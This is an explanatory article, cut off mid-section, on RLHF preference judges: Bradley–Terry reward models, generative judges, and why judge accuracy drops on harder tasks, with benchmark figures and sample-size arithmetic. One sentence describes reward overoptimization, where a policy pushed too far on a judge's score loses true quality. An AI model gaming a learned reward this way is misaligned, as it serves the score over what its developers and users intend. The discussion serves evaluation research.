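# Why learned preference judges become less reliable on harder tasks, and what each further gain costs in human comparisons

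## How a model learns to judge from human comparisons

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. After its first training, on large amounts of existing text, a model can produce many good and bad answers to the same request, so developers train it further to favour the good ones. To do this, they need a way to tell which answers are good. Some answers are checkable, meaning that a program can assess them without relying on anyone's preference, by running the model's code against unit tests or comparing a final number with a known solution. A summary or a piece of advice has no such test, so people have to judge its quality.

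People can't score every answer a model writes during training. *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes small research runs that each produced about 61,000 answers, all of which needed a score. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, the judge, to predict them. The model in training, called the policy, then learns from the judge's scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As the policy improves, people give it harder tasks, and the judge has to tell good answers from bad on tasks where the people it imitates may struggle themselves. Developers have to decide whether to trust the judge's scores on those tasks, and whether more human judgements would improve them.

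### From one choice to a score

A preference judge learns from comparisons. In each one, an annotator, a person paid to judge answers, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI gathered an early large collection for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), with 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a twenty-year-old about to go on a first date at the beach asks for tips. One model summarized the post as a question about what to bring and what to do. Another model added that this is a first date, that the pair will cycle there, and that the writer is nervous. Suppose an annotator picks the second summary.

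The training data record which answer an annotator chose, but not why. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic let annotators mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but used the marks only to discard the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. Each comparison therefore provides a single, noisy bit of information. In the summary project, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In the Anthropic project, researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63% of pairs.

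A reward model turns these bits into scores. Developers usually take an existing language model and add a final layer that outputs one number, so that the model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. No annotator ever supplied a score, so the training needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that A beats B at $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into

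$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

which is the logistic function of the score difference. If A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that an annotator will prefer A 73% of the time.

Training adjusts the model so that the choices annotators actually made become as probable as possible. For each comparison it minimises the pairwise loss

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

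Stiennon and colleagues used this loss in 2020, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) still starts from it. The table below shows the loss for four score gaps. The last column gives the slope of the loss, which is how strongly a comparison with that gap pushes the two scores apart.

| Score gap, chosen minus rejected | Predicted chance of the annotator's choice | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
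| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The model learns mostly from pairs it ranks incorrectly or by a narrow margin, and almost nothing from pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. This affects how many human comparisons each further gain requires.

Only differences between scores carry meaning, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses, because adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so a 4.0 for a poem and a 4.0 for a proof are not on a common scale either. The size of a gap is also ambiguous. If 73 in 100 annotators prefer A to B, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1, whether A is slightly better in a way everyone half notices or much better in a way a quarter of the annotators miss. The model also places all answers to a prompt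 on a single scale. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must beat C 88% of the time, but real people's preferences need not follow this rule. Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of a course on training from human feedback, calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation that worked early and remained in use.

Bai and colleagues tested whether people preferred the higher-scored answer as often as the gap in scores predicted. The predictions were very nearly right for a judge trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and slightly underconfident for one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. The test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, so the result gives little assurance about unfamiliar answers.

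### One number or a written verdict

A reward model of this kind reads an answer once and returns a number. It takes little compute but doesn't explain why one answer beat the other. The alternative is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Developers can prompt an existing model to do this without special training. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes such judges as broadly knowledgeable but prone to stylistic shortcuts. Developers can also train the model to judge, which makes it a generative reward model.

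Generative judges still learn from pairs of answers with a marked winner. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a system for Indian languages whose judge was trained on 262,834 examples. The judge scores each answer for helpfulness and ranks the two. In training, it receives 4 points for the correct ranking and loses 8 for a verdict that a program can't read. Its developers showed it every pair in both orders, which is a sensible precaution because prompted judges can change their verdict when the answers swap places. According to *R-Align* (2026), recent methods generally reward the final verdict without checking the reasoning behind it, so a judge can reach the correct verdict through faulty reasoning.

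Written reasoning makes judges more expensive to run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) observes that the strongest judges write long critiques and sample them many times, which makes judging a large part of the cost of each training step. However, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that reason produce better policies than judges that don't.

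An outcome reward model learns from labels that mark single answers as correct or incorrect, and a process reward model learns from labels on the individual steps of a solution, so neither needs people to state a preference between two answers.

### How the scores steer a policy

The simplest use of a judge is best-of-N, in which the policy generates N answers to a prompt and the judge scores them all to select the highest-scoring one. This does not change the policy. Because all N answers respond to the same prompt, it doesn't matter that scores for different prompts lack a common scale. It can matter if a developer pools answers to many prompts and fine-tunes on the highest-scoring answers overall. Lambert warns that this method can favour easy prompts.

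Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy writes an answer, the judge scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely next time. Most descriptions of RLHF add a penalty for straying from the starting model, and they measure the straying by KL divergence. To compute it, draw answers from the policy, take for each one the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy is to write it than the starting model was, and average. The policy then maximises

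$$\text{average score} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy has become 100 times likelier than the starting model to write a certain answer. The logarithm is 4.6, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the answer loses 0.46 points. On the Bradley–Terry scale that is the gap between two answers that annotators would split 61 to 39, so the change has to buy at least that much improvement to pay for itself.

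Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one style of answer and to keep its answers close to the kind the judge saw in training. Yin and colleagues left it out of their runs by setting $\beta$ to zero. Best-of-N also moves the answers away from the policy's usual ones, but the KL divergence is at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 for 16 answers. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, and a policy optimized too far for the judge's score can reach overoptimization, where true quality levels off or falls.

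### Two standards of accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer marked as better, so guessing gives 50%. The figure means little without knowing who marked the pairs.

The first standard for a judge is agreement with human annotators. Developers hold some comparisons back from training and count how often the judge reproduces the human choice. A perfect score is out of reach because annotators disagree with one another. On a pair where they split 73 to 27, even an ideal judge agrees with a randomly chosen annotator only 73% of the time. An accuracy in the seventies might therefore be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how much the annotators disagree.

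The second standard is a checkable answer. One solution passes the tests and the other fails, so the judge's choice is either right or wrong. *JURIST* (2026) trains a judge of computer code this way, rewarding it for selecting the correct solution. RewardBench, a public test for reward models, also tends to use pairs that can be checked. *R-Align* describes the differences within those pairs as "subtle yet verifiable". A judge can in principle reach 100% on such pairs, so any shortfall is a real error.

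A judge's results on the two standards can differ greatly. Bai and colleagues tested their judges on a handwritten pair of answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. The better answer is an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web. The worse one is fluent and detailed but gives the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The judges strongly preferred the worse one. Annotators had not been expected to check many facts, and they often chose answers with web links that didn't work. A judge that copies such choices faithfully does well by the first standard and badly by the second. The example is a little unfair, though, because people wrote the misleading answer and the judges had trained only on text by models. Unfamiliarity may therefore explain part of the failure.

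### Four senses of "harder"

When researchers report that a judge does worse on harder tasks, they may have any of four things in mind.

On a harder task, the two answers may be closer in quality. Annotators then split almost evenly between them, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts an accuracy near 50%. Low accuracy on such pairs doesn't necessarily mean the judge is flawed, and picking the worse answer does little harm.

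A task can also be harder because the problem itself is harder to solve. When one answer to a competition mathematics problem is right and the other is wrong, picking the wrong one is a serious error. But an annotator who can't solve the problem sees two plausible pages of algebra, and a judge that can't solve it is in much the same position. This kind of difficulty matters most when deciding whether to trust a judge on work beyond its annotators' ability.

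A long answer may take many steps to check, even if none of them is difficult. To assess a program, a judge must consider its running time, memory use and behaviour on unusual inputs, and a single mistake in any of these can decide the verdict. But more text does not always make judging harder. Bai and colleagues found that their judges were somewhat more accurate on the first exchange of a conversation than on later ones, and that accuracy was almost the same across all the later exchanges. The number of turns in a chat is probably a poor measure of the number of steps in an argument.

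Finally, a comparison may be hard because both answers are already good. When Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They named three causes that their measurement could not separate: telling sophisticated answers apart may take more ability, the training data contain few excellent answers, and two excellent answers tend to have similar scores. The third is the same problem as closeness in quality. The first two are weaknesses of the judge, and more data might fix the second. Successful training improves a policy's answers until most pairs contain two good ones, so Bai and colleagues expected diminishing returns from further training at high scores.

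### Where preference-trained judges remain in use in 2026

Checkable rewards are now used for much of the training in mathematics and programming. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* credits them with much of the recent progress in reasoning, and lists what they leave to learned judges: proofs, partial credit, open-ended answers and most of alignment (the effort to make models behave as people intend). Developers still use human preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions paid workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", and Google's (2026) summary of Gemini's training data lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training.

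For tasks that are easy to verify, the Chinese company DeepSeek still uses rule-based checks and test cases (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). For other tasks, it has replaced the one-number reward model, which needed extensive human annotation, with a generative judge that follows written grading criteria. The model being trained also acts as this judge, and it learns to judge and to answer together. DeepSeek reports better results with only a minimal set of human annotations. If that holds elsewhere, it changes the case for buying more comparisons.

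Yin and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward by training the same small model, with 4 billion parameters, once on mathematics problems with an answer checker and once on open-ended chat prompts with a reward model. The two versions scored almost the same on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, at 79.8% and 79.2%. On the harder AIME competition problems, the version trained with the checker scored slightly higher, 14.3% to 11.7%. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation, the version trained with the reward model won 61.2% of its match-ups and the other won 29.9%. Another language model judged those match-ups, so the wide margin partly reflects agreement between two learned judges.

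## Measuring how far a judge's accuracy falls on harder tasks

A single accuracy figure averages over easy and hard pairs of answers, so it can stay high while the judge fails on the tasks a developer cares about most. To measure how far accuracy falls, the developer chooses a standard for which answer is better, sorts the test pairs by one kind of difficulty, shows the judge each pair in both orders, and reports the accuracy at each level beside the accuracy expected from guessing. Published tests differ on all of these points, so readers need to do some arithmetic before comparing their scores.

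### People's votes can hide the fall

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested judges by both standards. To measure agreement with people, they used 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. To test judges on checkable answers, they took questions from existing benchmarks and had a single model answer each one 32 times. They then graded the answers with the benchmark's own checks and paired right answers with wrong ones.

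Judges agreed with the visitors' votes about as often on hard prompts as on easy ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on 69.3% of hard pairs and 67.0% of easy ones, and GPT-4o agreed on 68.5% of both. On checkable pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer 86% of the time for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 63% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. No other judge in the comparison did better than 59% on GPQA.

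Frick and colleagues also ran a baseline that nearly always prefers the longer answer. It agreed with the visitors on 59.8% of pairs, slightly more often than a 340-billion-parameter reward model did. It was right 46% of the time on checkable pairs and 31% of the time on programming problems.

A developer deciding whether to trust a judge on tasks beyond its annotators' ability should therefore test it on tasks whose answers can be checked. But developers need learned judges mainly for tasks without checkable answers, so the measured fall in accuracy applies to those tasks only by analogy.

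### One kind of difficulty at a time

MATH and GPQA differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so the drop in accuracy between them does not isolate the effect of difficulty. Sorting by length can mislead in a similar way. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,000 pairs of responses, made up of summaries and answers that must be based on a supplied text. It groups the pairs by text length and response length. In four of the five text-length groups, the accuracy of six strong judges was 18 to 43 points lower on the longest responses than on the shortest.

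Much of the apparent effect of answer length on accuracy may come from judges' tendency to favour longer answers, rather than from long answers being harder to check. The longest answers come disproportionately from one part of the test, in which both answers are sound and the judge should pick the more concise one. Answers there average 199 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), against 64 to 106 in the other parts. OpenAI's o1, the best judge overall, picked the concise answer in both presentation orders only 15% of the time.

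In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared the rankings of three reward models that score videos of robots at work with those of human evaluators, using seven categories of tasks of rising complexity. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs as the evaluators did when the task was picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low to mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position. For tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, it was 52% to 62%, not far above guessing.

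The decline is steady, but Tian and colleagues counted every pair to which an evaluator had given different scores, even if the scores were 50 and 51 out of 100. If robots handle tools about equally badly, their scores on tool tasks are close together, and that alone would pull accuracy towards 50%. Comparing accuracy only on pairs with similar gaps in human scores would show how much of the decline remains.

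### What guessing would score

Xu and colleagues showed the judge every pair twice, once in each order, and counted a pair as correct only if the judge picked the right answer both times. A judge that guesses at random on each run gets 25% of pairs right under this rule, compared with 50% on a single run.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) applied nearly the same rule to 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to a difficult question. It set the baseline for guessing at 50%, which is right for a reward model, whose scores don't depend on the order of the answers. For a judge that reads the two answers side by side, 25% is the better baseline. Most of the specially trained judges seemed to do much worse than chance when measured against 50%, but one of them, JudgeLM-7B, scored 25.1%, about what guessing would score. Another, PandaLM, scored 13.1%. A judge that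 always picked the first answer would score zero, so a score this low suggests a strong preference for one position or a habit of declaring ties.

A simple correction puts scores with different guessing levels on one scale:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{guessing}}{1 - \text{guessing}}$$

A chance-corrected score is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 56.6% and the best reward model 64.3%. Guessing would score 25% for GPT-4o and 50% for the reward model, so their corrected scores are 0.42 and 0.29, which puts GPT-4o ahead. The correction assumes that a judge either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Real judges do something in between, so the corrected score is only a rough guide.

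Accuracy also falls when a judge must pick the best of several answers instead of the better of two. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, gave 24 reward models four answers to the same question in different styles, with a prompt written so that one style fitted best. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the top model in pairwise accuracy, preferred the best-fitting answer to a given alternative 70.0% of the time, but ranked it above all three alternatives only 49.2% of the time. The task and the answers were the same, so the change in format alone accounts for the 21-point drop.

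*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models score about 20 points lower on its test than on the original RewardBench. Most of the new test has one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it scores on pairs. For a judge that was right on 95% of pairs, the extra wrong answers would lower the score by about 2.5 points if it picks at random on questions it can't answer, and by about 9 if its mistakes on the three wrong answers are independent. More than half of the fall must therefore have another cause. Two possible causes are that the questions are harder and that most of the prompts are new, whereas Tan and colleagues suspect that judges had trained on some of the original RewardBench material.

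*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is another example of a baseline that changes with difficulty. The paper describes small classifiers trained on the internal representations of reward models to test whether these encode qualities such as correctness. The easy version of the test has two labels and the hard version has three. The best model's average accuracy fell from 79.6% on the easy version to 67.0% on the hard one, but the accuracy expected from random guessing also fell, from 50% to 33%. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 59% and about 50%. The 50% baseline for the easy version may itself be too low. On one quality, complexity, five reward models all scored exactly 90.9%, probably because their classifiers gave every answer the more common label.

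### When most attempts failed

Unequal labels cause more trouble when a judge assesses one attempt at a time instead of choosing between two. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on recordings of computer-using agents, models that carry out tasks by clicking and typing in ordinary software. Each judge read the text record of a run and its last five screenshots, then classified the run as a success or failure. Three annotators had labelled every run, and senior reviewers settled disagreements.

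The full set has 1,019 runs, of which 43% succeeded. A hard subset, OSReward-Hard, has 284 runs, of which 30% succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best judge on the hard subset, with 69.7% accuracy, the same as a judge would get by always answering "fail".

Balanced accuracy exposes such a judge. It is the average of two rates, the share of successes that the judge accepts and the share of failures that it catches:

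$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{successes accepted} + \text{failures caught}\right)$$

A judge that always answers "fail" is right on every failure and wrong on every success, so it scores 50% whatever the proportion of each. The table applies the measure to OSReward-Hard.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "fail" | 0% | 100% | 70% | 50% |
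| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 77.3% | 63.0% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7% | 45.5% | 59.2% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 98.8% | 1.5% | 31.1% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 by almost 4 points on plain accuracy but trails it by 14 on balanced accuracy, where it is barely better than a judge that always gives the same answer. From the full set to the hard subset, plain accuracy drops by 20 to 43 points, depending on the judge, while balanced accuracy drops by 19 to 34. Plain accuracy drops most for judges that accept almost everything, partly because the hard subset contains more failures.

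Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the rates of accepted failures and rejected successes, but a developer may consider one error more serious. Accepted failures can do more damage in training because the policy learns to repeat them. When they do, it is better to report both rates. Across the 27 judges, accepted failures outnumbered rejected successes by three to one.

The mix of successes and failures can also distort a comparison by length. On OSWorld, an older set of computer tasks, Sun and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 76% to 57% once a run went past 16 steps. Failed runs that the judge accepted made up 88% of errors. In their own data, failed runs were markedly longer than successful ones. If the same holds on OSWorld, a lenient judge would be less accurate on long runs because more of them would be failures, even if they were no harder to assess. Separate accuracy rates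 for successes and failures at each length would show whether this explains the drop.

### How many pairs a test needs

Improvements to a judge are often small. When Sun and colleagues combined three top judges by majority vote, the combination beat the best single judge by about one point. A test needs many pairs to confirm a difference of that size.

Suppose two judges have an accuracy near 70% and each takes its own test of $n$ pairs. The 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about

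$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}$$

A measured gain of 1.1 points exceeds this margin only if $n$ is at least about 13,000 pairs per judge. At that sample size, a true gain of 1.1 points has only an even chance of passing the test, because the measured gain will fall below the true gain half the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 27,000 pairs per judge.

Giving both judges the same pairs greatly reduces the number needed. Pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy, so the noise comes only from pairs on which the judges disagree. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, about 6,300 pairs are enough instead of the 13,000, and if they disagree on 10%, about 3,200 are enough. Two versions of the same judge will often disagree that rarely, so this is the sensible way to test an upgrade.

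Few published tests come near these numbers. With 350 pairs, a JudgeBench score near 60% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, and a score on its 42 programming pairs has a margin of about 15. On OSReward-Hard, Claude Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 2.4 points, or seven runs, which is too little evidence for choosing between them. The 20-point fall from the full set to OSReward-Hard is far too large to be sampling noise. The 16,038 votes that Frick and colleagues collected could confirm a gain of one point, though only in agreement with visitors. Their checkable pairs provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would, because they drew five pairs from each question, and a judge that misunderstands a question may get all five wrong.

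### Hard sets chosen because judges fail on them

Many test-makers look for pairs that a judge is likely to get wrong, which exaggerates how far accuracy falls on harder tasks. Suppose a test-maker went further and kept only the pairs that a judge got wrong. A judge that was right on 80% of the original pairs would score zero on this "hard" set, however easy the pairs were. Some of those errors would also be due to chance. When Sun and colleagues reran judges on identical input with some randomness in the output, 6% to 9% of the verdicts changed.

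To build JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o and kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, reasoning that a model would struggle to tell such answers apart. They then built a second set in the same way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on its own, a fall of 19.5 points. Three models that had written neither set fell by 1, 4 and 7 points. The second set was thus a little harder in general, and roughly 15 points of Claude's fall came from selecting questions that Claude itself answered inconsistently.

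By the same calculation, GPT-4o's handicap on the pairs built from its answers is only 1 or 2 points. The effect evidently varies a lot between models, and sets of 270 and 350 pairs are too small to measure it precisely. Still, a developer who builds a hard test from one model's mistakes shouldn't use it to compare that model with others.

Selecting answer pairs on which judges disagree has an even more predictable result. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, took ten reward models and, for each pair of models, picked the answer pairs on which their scores differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then decided which answer was better. The ten models agreed with it between 24.9% and 91.6% of the time, averaging 49.9%. When two models prefer different answers, Claude agrees with only one of them, so the average has to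 be near 50% however hard the tasks are.

Such a test can rank models but can't measure their accuracy in ordinary use. The ranking also may not hold on other tests. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last here but had one of the higher scores in Zhou and Li's test, at 68.0% of pairs.

OSReward-Hard is a less clear case. Sun and colleagues drew it mostly from runs on which their annotators had disagreed. Senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates, kept 284 and corrected 18 labels. In principle, this selects runs by how hard they are for humans, regardless of how the judges perform on them. But subtracting the hard subset's results from the full set's shows that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-4o, a much older model, were both right on about 97% of the other 735 runs, though GPT-4o was right on only 39.4% of the hard subset.

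It would be surprising if annotator disagreement alone had separated the runs so cleanly. Either judges tend to fail on the same runs that people find difficult, or the judges' failures influenced the selection. Sun and colleagues do describe the hard runs as ones where current judges commonly fail. In either case, the 20-point fall was measured on deliberately deceptive cases, such as a failed run whose record reads like a success. A typical difficult task probably lowers a judge's accuracy by less. Labels on disputed cases are also more likely to be wrong, which limits the score any judge can reach.

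### Which falls newer judges have closed

JudgeBench gives the clearest evidence of progress. The table compares GPT-4o with the best reward model tested and with o3-mini, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering.

| Kind of question | Pairs | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high effort) | Best reward model overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 50.7% | 67.5% | 59.7% |
| Reasoning | 98 | 54.1% | 89.8% | 66.3% |
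| Mathematics | 56 | 75.0% | 87.5% | 83.9% |
| Programming | 42 | 59.5% | 100% | 50.0% |
| All | 350 | 56.6% | 80.9% | 64.3% |

The 24-point gain is far larger than GPT-4o's handicap on this set. On programming, o3-mini made no errors, while four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing. Reasoning helped much less on knowledge questions, perhaps because a judge can't work out a fact it never learned. o3-mini's overall score also rose with effort, from 70.6% at low effort to 80.9% at high effort.

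On RewardBench 2, accuracy varies more between kinds of question than between judges. As of mid-2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall score, 77.2%. Several judges exceeded 90% at recognising which answer handled a potentially harmful request properly. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.1%, and the best traditional model, which rates an answer with a single number, scored 70.5%. Nearly all judges did poorly on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.3% on these and Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9%, where guessing would score 25%. This drop has little to do with how hard the task is for a person, because the judge has to inspect every letter. A developer would do better to use a short program, which can check such an instruction perfectly.

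Reasoning brought mixed results on Xu and colleagues' pairs, where o1 judged 55.3% correctly, up from 45.8% for GPT-4o. Most of the improvement came in two areas. When the supplied text contained the answer and one response refused to give it, o1 chose the useful response 96% of the time, up from 64%. Accuracy at spotting unsupported statements in answers to questions rose from 68% to 84%. But o1 did no better than GPT-4o where refusing was correct (48% against 52%), and barely better on conciseness. In both cases the wrong choice is the answer that offers more, and better reasoning didn't remove the preference for it.

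A judge can also reach the correct verdict without applying the right criterion, so accuracy can overstate how well it judges. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations that six judges gave for their correct verdicts and check whether each judge had applied the right criterion. When only verdicts that passed this check counted as correct, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. GPT-4o can make mistakes in this check too, so the exact figure is uncertain.

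OSReward provides the best evidence for more recent models. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, balanced accuracy rose from 82.9% to 89.8% on the full set and from 53.9% to 67.0% on the hard subset, so the gap between the two sets shrank from 29 points to 23. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap is 20 points. Progress was uneven, since GPT-5 scored only 53.8% on the hard subset, no better than GPT-4o. Longer reasoning helped much less than it had on JudgeBench. Raising GPT-5.5 from medium to the highest effort increased its accuracy on the full set from 89.0% to 90.4%.

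The robot test supports the same conclusion, because one of its three reward models was GPT-5 with a suitable prompt, and its accuracy also declined as the tasks grew more complex. Newer judges have therefore improved most where the evidence is in the answer itself and they can work through it step by step. Their accuracy still falls considerably on harder tasks when they have to establish what happened on a screen or in a room.

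Zhou and Li tested another sense of "harder", in which all the answers are good. They checked that the mathematics and programming answers were correct, so a judge had to recognise which correct answer suited the request. The top model chose the fitting answer in 73.1% of pairs for ordinary chat and 65.9% for reasoning questions. A low score on these reasoning questions suggests that the judge pays too little attention to what the particular user asked for, and is not evidence of how well it does mathematics.

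## Finding out why the judge fails

A judge can lose accuracy on hard tasks for at least six reasons, which need to be handled differently. New comparisons can improve its accuracy on a kind of answer that was rare in its training data, but they can't settle which of two equally good answers is better. To separate the causes, a developer changes one thing at a time, such as how close the two answers are or what information the judge receives. Several causes often act together, so finding one doesn't rule out the others.

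### The two answers are close in quality

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly a judge's accuracy depends on the gap in quality between the two answers. Meta's annotators marked how much better the chosen answer was, and the team trained one judge for helpfulness and another for safety.

| Annotator's mark | Helpfulness judge, helpfulness pairs | Safety judge, safety pairs |
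|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

On the closest pairs, both judges did little better than guessing. The annotators also agreed with each other less often on close pairs, so part of the drop in accuracy was unavoidable for any judge.

Overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of pairs. If 30 in every 100 helpfulness pairs moved from the top row to the bottom one, it would drop by about 8 points, even though the judge had not changed. This could happen if a policy's answers became more alike.

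Touvron and colleagues thought that accuracy on clearly different answers mattered most for improving the policy. The helpfulness judge still got almost one in five of those pairs wrong, and similarity between the answers is a poor explanation for these errors.

A developer can test for closeness by giving the same pairs to several annotators. On a pair where a share $p$ of annotators prefers the more popular answer, two annotators agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, while an ideal judge agrees with one annotator with probability $p$. If annotators agree with each other on 61% of pairs, the best possible judge would match a single annotator on at most about 73%. A judge that already scores 70% can improve only slightly on those pairs. If accuracy is low even on pairs where all the annotators agree, the developer should look for another cause.

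Sometimes this check rules out annotator noise almost immediately. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model-written answers, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967. When raters agree that closely, random disagreement between them can't explain much of the difference between their ratings and a judge's. But a high correlation is easier to reach when the answers vary widely in quality, so it is weaker evidence of how consistently people would rank two similar answers.

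### Both answers are good

Bai and colleagues named three reasons a judge is less accurate on pairs of good answers: the judge has limited ability, it has seen too few examples, and the answers are close in quality. Their later results show the same decline across successive policies. A judge trained on all their helpfulness data was right on 74% of pairs from the original model, 70% from a model that used best-of-N, and 67% from models trained by reinforcement learning.

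Closeness is the easiest of the three effects to remove. The developer compares the judge's accuracy on pairs of good answers with its accuracy on pairs of mediocre answers that split annotators to the same degree. If the difference in accuracy disappears, closeness was the cause. The developer should use human judgment or a checkable standard to decide which answers count as good. Bai and colleagues used the judge's own scores, but requiring both scores to be high leaves less room for a gap between them, which by itself lowers the expected accuracy.

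The developer can test whether the judge lacks examples by keeping the number of comparisons fixed and changing which answers they cover. Bai and colleagues trained one judge on about 44,000 comparisons from the original model and another on the same number, split equally among the original model, best-of-N and the trained policies. They then trained a policy with each judge, and annotators clearly preferred the one trained with the mixed-set judge. Covering better answers evidently helped, but the mixed set also contained text more like what the new policies would write, so the benefit may have come partly from the judge's familiarity with such text.

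The remaining errors may come from the judge's lack of ability. If so, a larger judge trained on the same comparisons would improve most on pairs where both answers are good.

### The judge can't solve the problem

A judge that sees a question and an answer, but no solution, may have to solve the problem itself. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of this. The judge solves the problem correctly with probability $c$ and accepts an answer only if it matches its own, so it accepts a correct answer with probability $c$. It accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, which happens with probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$ if there are $k$ possible answers and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones.

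The model predicts the judge's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For this judge,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + c - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right)$$

On multiple-choice questions with four options, a judge that solves 70% of them scores 0.80 at telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge that solves 25%, the same as guessing, scores 0.50, which is no better than chance. When answers are free text, two independent mistakes are rarely the same, so the 70% solver's score rises to 0.85.

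But judges often make the same mistakes as the models they judge. If the 70% solver always made the same mistake as the model it was judging, its AUROC on the four-option questions would drop from 0.80 to 0.70. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the formula as an upper bound. In their tests, judges separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance on research mathematics, where they could solve very little, but did usefully well on factual questions and graduate-level science.

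*Competence, Not Accuracy* also notes that AUROC can overstate a judge's ability. Correct answers come mostly from easy questions, so a judge that gives high scores to any answer to an easy question can beat chance without reading the answers. Comparing only answers to the same question removes this advantage.

#### Testing with a reference answer

The strongest evidence that this mechanism matters comes from giving judges the solution. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six models answered every question, and people marked the answers. Five of the models then judged pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect.

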